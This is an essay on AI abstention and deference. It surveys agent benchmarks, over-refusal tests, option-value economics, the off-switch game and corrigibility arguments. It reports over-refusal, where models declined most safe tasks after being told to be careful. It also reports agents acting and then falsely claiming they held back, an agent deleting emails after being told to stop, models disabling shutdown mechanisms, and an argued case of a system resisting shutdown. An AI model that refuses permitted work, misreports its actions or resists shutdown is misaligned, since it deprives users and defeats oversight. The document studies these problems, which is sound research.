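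A system can also decline to act when it lacks approval or enough information. When the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Anthropic's agent stops and asks the user, and if it is running without a user to ask, the process ends. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that blocks an action when the records are too incomplete to judge it. With full records, the gate cut the number of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. With partial records, the agent completed 76.7 per cent of its harmless tasks.

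Letting the agent act under close watch, instead of having it ask first, suits mistakes that people can undo. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. An interruption may come too late to prevent an irreversible step. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox after she told it to stop, although she had earlier told it to confirm before acting.

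Treating silence as refusal protects people when the overseer is absent, but the overseers in these studies usually answered, and usually said yes. Offering only "allow" and "deny" forces an unsure overseer to guess whether the grief pill is acceptable. If the system lets the overseer answer "I don't know" and then waits, it should not count the pill as a familiar case. Otherwise, it would use the overseer's uncertainty to justify the next pill.

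## How current language models hold back

An overseer can refuse only what an agent shows them, so oversight depends heavily on the agent noticing by itself when it should stop. Researchers now test directly whether agents do this, mostly on office tasks.

### Eight reasons to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores 0. An agent that abstained at random with probability p on each task would get both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

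The reasons to stop fall into eight scenarios. The agent can recognise the first five before it starts but discovers the last three only while it works. The scores are averages over all models tested.

| Scenario | Example | Pairs with both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
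| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris for the day the user flies to Paris | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Post the user's salary details in the company chat | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error, and no other tool can replace it | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
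| Emerging risk | Clear out a folder whose files turn out to carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |

An agent counts as abstaining only if it says it is refusing or asking and has not carried out the critical action. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models, all released by May 2026, once on each task. The last column below covers only pairs in which the model correctly did the task it should have done, and shows how often it held back on the other task.

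| Model | Developer | Pairs with both tasks right | Held back, given that it could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 49.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.7% | 64.0% |
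| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 33.0% | 40.9% |

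The margin of error on each overall score is about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little. The gap between acting and abstaining is clearer: on average, the models did the job in 80.6 per cent of the cases where they should have, but abstained in only 59.1 per cent of the cases where they should have. The top two models had the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should do and 65.4 per cent of those it should not, while Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 76.5 and 79.0 per cent.

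More capable models did not reliably abstain better. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at doing tasks and worse at abstaining. The models were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8 per cent of tasks that asked only for a report.

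In about a fifth of the runs where a model should have abstained, it went ahead without objecting. In another 18 per cent it did not act but never said it was declining. In 2.6 per cent it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

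When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. A system that followed the approval rule could likewise work out that an option scores badly on one reading and then choose it anyway, so the result of the check has to control the action.

Of the eight scenarios, "Clean up my Gmail" comes closest to value ambiguity, because the instruction has several readings that call for different actions. But the user knows which one they meant and can say so. The user can also clear up the missing patient's name and the salary post. None of the scenarios involves a conflict between plausible accounts of human values, so a model could score 100 per cent and still release the grief pill on a clear, confirmed request.

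### Stopping too seldom and too often

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents fail to stop when they should because of how developers score them. Most tests count completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps before finishing. They call the resulting tendency to keep going "compliance bias" and name three gaps that should make an agent pause.

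| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when the company employs two Sarahs | Ask for the missing detail |
| Verification | The agent restarts a server but cannot tell whether it is running again | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person |
| Authority | The user asks for a $5,000 bonus that needs explicit approval | State exactly what it will do and ask for approval |

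The study tested seven models on 144 scenarios about personnel records and servers. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should have stopped. In the 24 safe ones, the user had supplied everything it needed, including permission. The plain instructions told the model to be efficient and not to delay. A second version advised it not to guess and to make sure that the user wanted sensitive actions. In the third set-up, a separate program checked each action before it ran, and another model judged whether the user had authorised it. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe ones in which it went ahead.

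| Model | Plain instructions | Advice to be careful | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
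| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

Under the plain instructions, Llama 3.1 went ahead in about half of the hazardous scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 held back in about 70 per cent of the safe ones. Adding two sentences of advice made GPT-4o stop far more often when it should, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. In one safe scenario, the assistant had offered to pay a named employee a bonus and the user had replied "Yes, confirmed", so asking again counted as an error.

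The separate check improved results for every model, and only Llama became less useful than it was with the plain instructions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the check, because the instructions in that set-up also told the model not to ask again once the user had agreed. There are also few safe scenarios, and most are paraphrases of one another.

Older tests measure needless refusal in single replies. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2024, consists of safe requests that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (close a program). OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is a larger test of the same kind and shows a trade-off between rejecting toxic requests and answering innocent ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian object that such tests cannot show how often a model goes ahead when it should refuse. Paired tasks measure both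 errors.

### Reasoning training and the habit of answering

Training a model to reason at length can make it worse at noticing that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. One question gives a dog's dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much the dog should have, without stating its weight. Two models with reasoning training abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. Letting a model reason for longer made it more accurate on questions that had answers, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

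The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but do not state this.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on problems with checkable answers. If that training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining scores the same as a mistake. In Chow's terms, d is then 1, so his rule never calls for abstaining. Results from one family of models with published training stages fit this explanation. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages and fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

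The loss is not inevitable. A system prompt that described when to hold back made both kinds of model abstain more, with little increase in needless abstention. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later gains in the Claude and Gemini families show that developers can improve restraint and ability together.

### A preference for inaction

In moral dilemmas, models may lean toward inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the participants. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found omission bias again, and every model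 except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Such a model could answer "no" both to "Should the doctor release the pill?" and to "Should the doctor hold the pill back?"

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. In one example, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether to tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend will proceed unless stopped, and the model must say whether to intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should be put down answers "yes" and then "no". A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

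To find contested cases, the researchers had a language model answer each dilemma from five moral perspectives, including utilitarianism and an ethics of care. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Without an assigned perspective, eight models answered "no" to both versions of about 30 per cent of these dilemmas, compared with about 12 per cent of a sample of the 439 excluded dilemmas. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. All eight are small or older models. Prompting them to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though some then leaned towards action instead.

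A "no" to both versions is a poor sign that a dilemma is contested, though the higher rate on contested dilemmas might suggest that the models detect the disagreement. At these rates, it would flag about 65 of the 218 contested dilemmas and 53 of the other 439. It would miss 70 per cent of the contested cases, and nearly half of the dilemmas it flagged would not be contested.

### Why inaction is not recognition

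A model biased towards inaction and a system that follows the approval rule can behave identically on a contested case. Suppose a company will release the grief pill tomorrow unless the medical AI stops it. Stopping the release loses 30 on the welfare reading compared with letting it go ahead, so the rule does not approve stopping it either.

| Situation | Model biased towards inaction | System following the approval rule |
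|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic needs the system's go-ahead | Does not release it | Releases it |
| The pill needs the system's go-ahead | Does not release it | Does not release it, and can report that the readings conflict |
| The pill goes out unless the system stops it | Lets it go out | Lets it go out, and can report that the readings conflict |

The antibiotic case distinguishes the two, because every reading approves of the antibiotic and only the biased model withholds it. A test of whether models recognise value ambiguity therefore needs settled cases as well as contested ones, and it must let the model say that a question is contested. Most moral tests don't do this. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for instance, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet to pick an option whenever they declined to answer a dilemma, which removed the abstentions that such a test needs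 to measure.

The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the rule. Whoever sets the default decides what happens to a contested option, so a company could get the pill past a cautious AI by scheduling its release first.

A model's hesitation may also depend on how a question is presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement. A researcher who sees a model hesitate over the grief pill would have to check that it still hesitates when the question is asked in a different form.

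AbstentionBench is closer to a test of contested values than the agent benchmarks are. It includes moral dilemmas and questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint, and it counts declining to give a definite answer as a success. But these questions are a small part of a collection that mostly tests missing facts, false assumptions and outdated knowledge. The agent benchmarks test missing information, faulty tools and risk. Good results on them would support the claim that a model can stop when it has a recognisable reason to, which any system following the approval rule must be able to do.

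None of these studies tests a superintelligence or options that people have never faced. The testers planted each reason to stop, so they knew what it was. With a new option, such as the grief treatment that uses digital copies, they might not see the reason to stop.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish instructions on when a model should hold back. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that being unhelpful has real downsides. It warns against citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. On long tasks, it asks Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, for example by making its choices easy to reverse. It says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

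The constitution's advice on values comes closer to the approval rule. Under it, Claude should favour conduct that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour even when its own moral reasoning leads to a different conclusion. That would count against releasing the grief pill. But wide acceptability is a looser standard than approval on every reading, and the constitution leaves the balance to Claude's judgement. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which Claude can always comply with by refusing, although it says a refusal can still be wrong for other reasons.

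Under OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version), a model should weigh the potential harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. It should often make a reasonable assumption and state it, but take more care over side effects that are hard to reverse and stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to. On disputed moral questions, it should describe the main positions fairly, but it should say plainly that practices such as slavery are wrong.

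Much of this guidance on contested values concerns conversation, where a model can present both sides and leave the choice to the reader. An agent that controls the release of the pill cannot do that, because it must either release the pill or withhold it.

A model may also fail to follow its instructions. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

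## The value of waiting

A company that shelves a model can still release it later, but it may be unable to undo the effects of a release. The approval rule does not account for this asymmetry, because it scores doing nothing at 0 whether the system declines permanently or waits a year and reconsiders. Waiting can be worth much more than 0, and economists have calculated how much.

### An act that nobody can undo

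*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wild land that nobody could later restore. It finds that if an act is irreversible and knowledge about its effects will improve, comparing today's expected values understates the value of waiting. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

Suppose an act gains 100 if it turns out to be good and loses 300 if it turns out to be bad, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it is good. Acting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so a system that maximizes expected value would act rather than do nothing. But suppose the system will learn within a year whether the act is good, and delaying the act by a year preserves 90 per cent of its gain. If the system waits, it will act only if the act is good, so waiting has an expected value of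 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 60 and reduces the expected gain by only 8.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in a simple form. Let $B_1$ be the later benefit of developing the land and $B_0$ the later benefit of leaving it wild. Option value, which is what we gain by keeping a choice open until we know more, is

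$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]).$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of choosing now based on averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. In the example, someone who put off the act for a year but learned nothing would expect 72 − 60 = 12 from it, so the option value is 72 − 12 = 60.

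### When waiting stops paying

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something while waiting. Let q be the chance that the system learns the truth during the year. If it doesn't, it acts at the end of the year on what it knew at the start. The expected value of waiting is 72q + 12(1 − q), or 12 + 60q, minus any other loss from delay.

| Chance of learning the truth | Value of waiting | Value of acting now | Highest extra cost of delay worth paying |
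|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 20 | None |
| 10% | 18 | 20 | None |
| 50% | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| 100% | 72 | 20 | 52 |

If delay has no extra downside, waiting is better than acting once the chance of learning whether the act is good exceeds about 13 per cent. Even if the system is certain to learn this, waiting is better only until the probability that the act is good reaches about 97 per cent.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But some facts emerge only if someone acts. Nobody will learn what the grief pill does to a marriage over ten years unless people take it. In such cases we may learn more from a small, voluntary trial than from waiting, provided that the trial itself does nothing irreversible.

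A trial is a partial choice, but the original results covered only all-or-nothing decisions or linear benefits. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely outside those cases, against earlier work that found many exceptions. In one disputed case, a firm must buy machinery before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery now. A cautious AI might likewise build laboratories early to have more choices later, so keeping options open sometimes requires acting.

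### Waiting for an answer about values

Economists first applied option value to uncertain facts, such as what a piece of land would yield. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applied it to uncertainty about what people will want in future, and concluded that such uncertainty can also be a powerful reason for conservation. The argument that a superintelligence should wait on contested values has the same form and needs four premises. Each row below changes one assumption of the worked example and keeps the others, including the assumption that learning is certain.

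| Premise | What the example assumes | When acting now becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| The option survives | It is certain to remain available | Its chance of remaining available is below 28% |
| Moral knowledge improves | The verdict after a year is always right | The verdict is right less than 61% of the time |
| Delay is cheap | The act keeps 90% of its gain | The act keeps less than 25% of its gain |
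| The default is safe | Nothing goes wrong in the meantime | The expected harm from waiting exceeds 52 |

Each premise can be somewhat wrong without changing the answer, but several small errors together can change it. Suppose the option has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, and the expected harm from waiting is 20. Waiting is then worth only about 12, which is less than acting now, although it would still beat acting now if only one of these failures occurred. A system bound by the approval rule would not act now anyway, so for that system waiting only has to beat declining for good, which is worth 0.

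Because rival readings of human values share no common unit, these sums show how the argument works but cannot settle a real case.

### A long period of reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that a whole civilisation should wait before making choices that could lock in its future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then spends a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. People could act boldly before finishing it, but they should be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each step that could lock in the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill considers a full long reflection unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

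Delay does little harm on readings of human values that give great weight to future generations, but much more on readings that give priority to people now alive. Ord notes that the part of the universe that people could ever reach shrinks by only about one part in several billion each year, so the far future would lose almost nothing if people spent a thousand years thinking first. But about 60 million people die every year, and if a contested technology could have saved some of them, a one-year delay would let those people die.

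Ord's plan depends on the default being safe, which is why he puts security before reflection. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could stop everyone from taking irreversible steps, and that such a government might never give up its power. In that case, waiting would itself have an irreversible result. Without such a government, the option may also be lost, because a less cautious developer could release the grief pill while everyone else was still thinking.

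People disagree most about whether moral knowledge would improve. Christiano is optimistic that people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could make progress by deliberating for a long time. The researcher Wei Dai doubts that this would happen by default. He compares a human to a badly designed AI that nobody understands and that has proved safe only on a narrow range of inputs. New technology, new power and the arguments of persuasive machines lie outside that range and could corrupt people's values instead of clarifying them.

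If people would come to approve of the pill whether or not it was good, for instance because they had grown used to the idea, the system would learn nothing from their approval after a year. That case is the top row of the first table, where waiting is worth 12 and acting now is worth 20. Reflection has option value only if its conclusion depends on whether the act is good. On some views of ethics, there is no fact about whether the act is good, and reflection instead gives people a settled view of their own.

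### Why an uncertain machine would let people stop it

A system that waits also has to let people keep it waiting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty could give it a reason to. In their game, a robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know U. The human cannot write down her preferences, but she can tell whether this action would be good for her, so she allows it if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

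$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0).$$

This is Fisher's option value with doing nothing as the other choice. In the worked example, deferring is worth 80 and acting is worth 20, so Δ is 60. The human answers at once, so the robot loses nothing through delay. The robot gains more from deferring when its uncertainty is more evenly balanced between good and bad, and it gains nothing if it is certain of U.

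The result requires a human who judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can remove the robot's incentive to ask first. In one example, a robot could book a hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot does better to book without asking.

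The error rate at which deferring stops being the better choice depends on the stakes. In the worked example, where a bad act loses 300, it is about 43 per cent. But deferring can add little when the reviewer approves nearly everything. If a reviewer refuses 14 per cent of bad acts, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and 3 per cent of good ones, deferring is worth 26, compared with 20 for acting without permission.

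Designers might try to strengthen the incentive by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. This is a serious drawback for a superintelligence, which is useful because it can find many options.

Neth adds that a robot that defers must carry out the human's answer, whereas one that is only learning can ignore it. If Alice misleads the robot 2 per cent of the time, it gains nothing from hearing her, because it will book regardless of her answer. Whether it obeys her then depends on its initial beliefs, which designers may find as hard to get right as its goals. Neth applies this to a robot that plans to stop climate change by a method that irreversibly turns the sky orange. If it is confident that people would approve and thinks their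 answers slightly unreliable, it goes ahead without asking.

Neth points out that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. So a designer who builds a system to choose by the worst plausible reading cannot assume that it will also choose to ask.

### When the machine has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects more broadly that if a system defers only because people know something it doesn't, its reason to defer weakens as it learns.

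Its example is a system that considers three possible accounts of its true goal. The system starts to pursue goal 1 and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that goal 1 is wrong and that goals 2 and 3 are equally likely. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a compromise between the two would score 40 on whichever is right, while the programmers, who know the right one, would score 60 if left alone. The system then prefers being switched off to compromising. But it could score 90 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal. A capable system can foresee this from the start, so it may resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly concede in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information may have reason to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

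Some defenders of the approach reply that a system that had really learned what people value might not need correcting. Arbital accepts that such a system would solve the problem, but doubts that anyone knows how to write down a starting set of possible goals from which the evidence would reliably lead to the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People can correct its guess about the colour but not its goal of making paperclips, because it was never uncertain about that goal.

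Making the system's uncertainty about its goal permanent does not help. If nothing people do could reveal the right goal, the system has no reason to consult them. According to Arbital, it would then average over the goals it still considers possible and act as if that average were its fixed goal.

The grief pill is close to this case. The off-switch game assumes that the human already knows whether the action is good for her, but nobody has a settled view about abolishing grief. The incentive to defer is therefore weakest on the questions for which the approval rule was designed. The rule avoids the averaging by keeping every surviving reading and abstaining while they conflict. But the designers have to build that rule in, since a system that maximises expected value would not adopt it merely because it was uncertain.

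### People who cannot rank two options

A person with no settled view can also mislead a system that learns from her choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (December 2025) reconsidered the off-switch game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their version, the human sends the robot a set of her past choices, and the robot estimates her utility from them.

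They confirm that a robot must be uncertain to defer to a human who sometimes errs. They show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In 1,000 simulated games, each robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

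Their argument about incomplete preferences concerns the human's preferences, not the robot's. A person's preferences are incomplete if she neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Suppose a widow values both relief from pain and her bond with her husband, and cannot rank the grief pill against ordinary mourning. If a form makes her choose, she may pick the pill on Monday and mourning on Tuesday. A robot that assumes her ranking is complete will treat the reversal as an error, conclude that she judges badly, and have less reason to defer to her. If the form lets her choose both or neither, the robot can learn that she has two conflicting standards. Most current training on human preferences forces a choice, so it discards the evidence of value ambiguity that a cautious system needs.

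To make shutdown reliable, Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot compare options first by whether they obey an instruction to shut down, and only then by how well they do the task. They call such utilities non-Archimedean because no amount of task performance can outweigh obedience. This answers fully updated deference in a different way, since the robot obeys because of the ordering and not because it still has something to learn. It would still have to acquire the ordering in training. The paper cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to outrank the user's messages.

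### Keeping options open under many goals

Designers could also reward a system for keeping options open without telling it which options matter. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main reward R and a list of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let $Q_i(a)$ be how well the agent could still pursue auxiliary goal i after action a, and $Q_i(\varnothing)$ how well it could do so after doing nothing for a step. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

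$$R(a) - \lambda \sum_i \lvert Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing) \rvert.$$

Suppose an agent could score 50, 20 and 8 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 50, 5 and 20 after some action. The absolute changes are 0, 15 and 12, which total 27. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 13.5, so the agent will not take the action for a reward of 10. The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from accumulating power.

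In small simulated worlds, agents with randomly generated auxiliary goals still completed their tasks while avoiding unwanted side effects. Turner and others later found similar behaviour in a larger simulated environment with only one random auxiliary goal. Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things, such as being able to move around and having nearby objects intact.

However, the method measures what the agent can still do, not what people can. After releasing the grief pill, a medical AI could pursue most random goals about as well as before, so the penalty might be small even if people had lost the ability to mourn. Curing a major disease might change the agent's opportunities far more and incur a larger penalty. The designers could add auxiliary goals that depend on mourning, but only if they knew that mourning might matter. The penalty also depends on what counts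 as doing nothing, which is hard to define for a system that already runs a hospital.

### Whether "reversible" depends on what matters

Dai has argued that the same difficulty affects the word "reversible". In a discussion under a 2018 post by Christiano, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended a view close to Christiano's, in which an AI would check with people before taking high-impact or irreversible steps. Dai replied that nobody can say which steps those are without a utility function. We can never restore the world exactly, so calling an act reversible means that we can recover whatever mattered. He gave the example of someone who cares only about preventing suffering and thinks that the spread of life into space would greatly increase it. For that person, an hour spent on anything except stopping the spread is an irreversible loss.

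Shah answered that the AI needs only a rough sense of what people would find crazy, much as an employee knows which decisions to take to a manager. He had in mind something like continuing the status quo, where the AI could gradually take on new kinds of action while risk-averse people worked out what they wanted. Dai thought this moved the difficulty to the people who answer. An AI that asks about a step far outside their experience might get a bad answer or even damage their judgement. It would have to break the question into smaller ones they could safely handle, which requires considerable skill.

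Shah's test works best for obviously strange acts, such as taking stars apart. It works less well for the grief pill, which looks like any other tablet from a pharmacy. Whether taking the pill is reversible depends on the reading. On the welfare reading, it may be enough that a patient can stop. On the attachment reading, a father who took it through the year after his daughter's death has permanently lost that year of mourning. Waiting also causes irreversible losses on the welfare reading, because a mother who grieves for a year while the system waits cannot get that year back.

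A designer could treat a step as irreversible if it is an irreversible loss on any plausible reading. This rule would block the pill's release, but it would also make the year of waiting irreversible. Option value favours waiting only when waiting keeps more options open than acting does, so the designer has to compare the father's lost year with the mother's.

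## Whether a cautious superintelligence could act at all

The mother who grieves for a year while the system waits could complain that the system harmed her by doing nothing. The approval rule can't account for her complaint, because doing nothing has so far been assumed to score 0 on every reading. If inaction is scored like any other option, the rule may reject it too, leaving the system with no permitted option.

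The objection that the rule causes paralysis has three premises:

1. Any act with large effects harms something that at least one plausible reading protects.
2. Doing nothing also has effects that at least one plausible reading condemns.
3. The rule permits an option only if every plausible reading scores it at or above the threshold.

The rule therefore permits nothing when the stakes are large. In the running example, suppose the antibiotic is unavailable and, under the welfare reading, the mourners' avoidable pain counts against a system that could have ended it.

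| Option | Welfare | Autonomy | Attachment | Lowest | Approved at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief pill | 30 | 4 | −8 | −8 | No |
| Doing nothing | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |

The system will do one of these two things whatever the rule says, so the rule gives it no guidance. Decision theorists often describe an agent by a choice function, which takes a list of options and returns the acceptable ones. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, follows the usual practice of requiring a choice function to return at least one option. He notes that some theorists make this requirement easier to satisfy by assuming the agent can always abstain. That assumption does not help here, because abstaining is already on the list and the rule rejects it.

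The first premise is too strong as stated, since every reading approved the antibiotic. The number of large acts that pass depends on how many readings the system keeps and how much they differ. In the exploding bandit game, the guardrail that kept nearly every hypothesis blocked almost every action. A hundred independent judges would leave very few options open, but readings that share most of their content would leave many more.

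### Harms that nobody can foresee

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) defends something like the first premise even for trivial acts. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even milliseconds of delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person affects other people's lives, including when they conceive. Over the centuries the trip causes some early deaths and prevents others, and nobody can tell which.

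If causing a death and preventing one counted equally, the deaths a trip causes and prevents would roughly cancel. But common-sense morality holds that the reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit, and stronger than the reasons against letting the same harm happen. Suppose that the trip causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, and that a death you cause counts double. The trip scores −200 + 100 = −100. If you stay at home, 100 people still die and 100 survive, but you only allow this, so the score is −100 + 100 = 0. This reasoning implies that you should stay at home and, more generally, do as little as possible.

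MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and use it to argue that common-sense morality has to change. But the argument is a problem for the approval rule even if common-sense morality is wrong. A single objecting reading is enough to block an action under the rule, and any reasonable set of readings will include a moral view that so many people hold.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no single probability cut-off for ignoring unlikely effects works for harms of every size. Suppose a button gives you a small benefit and has a chance of killing one person that falls just below the cut-off. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider pressing it.

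Another reply is that the trip wrongs nobody, because no particular person could expect to be worse off. They answer with the example of an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more passengers. Buying it might lower everyone's risk of death, but they think it would be wrong for the community to buy it. People who don't share that intuition can accept a similar reply from Charlotte Unruh (2023), which D'Alessandro endorses in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). On her view, causing harm is worse than allowing it only if the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm.

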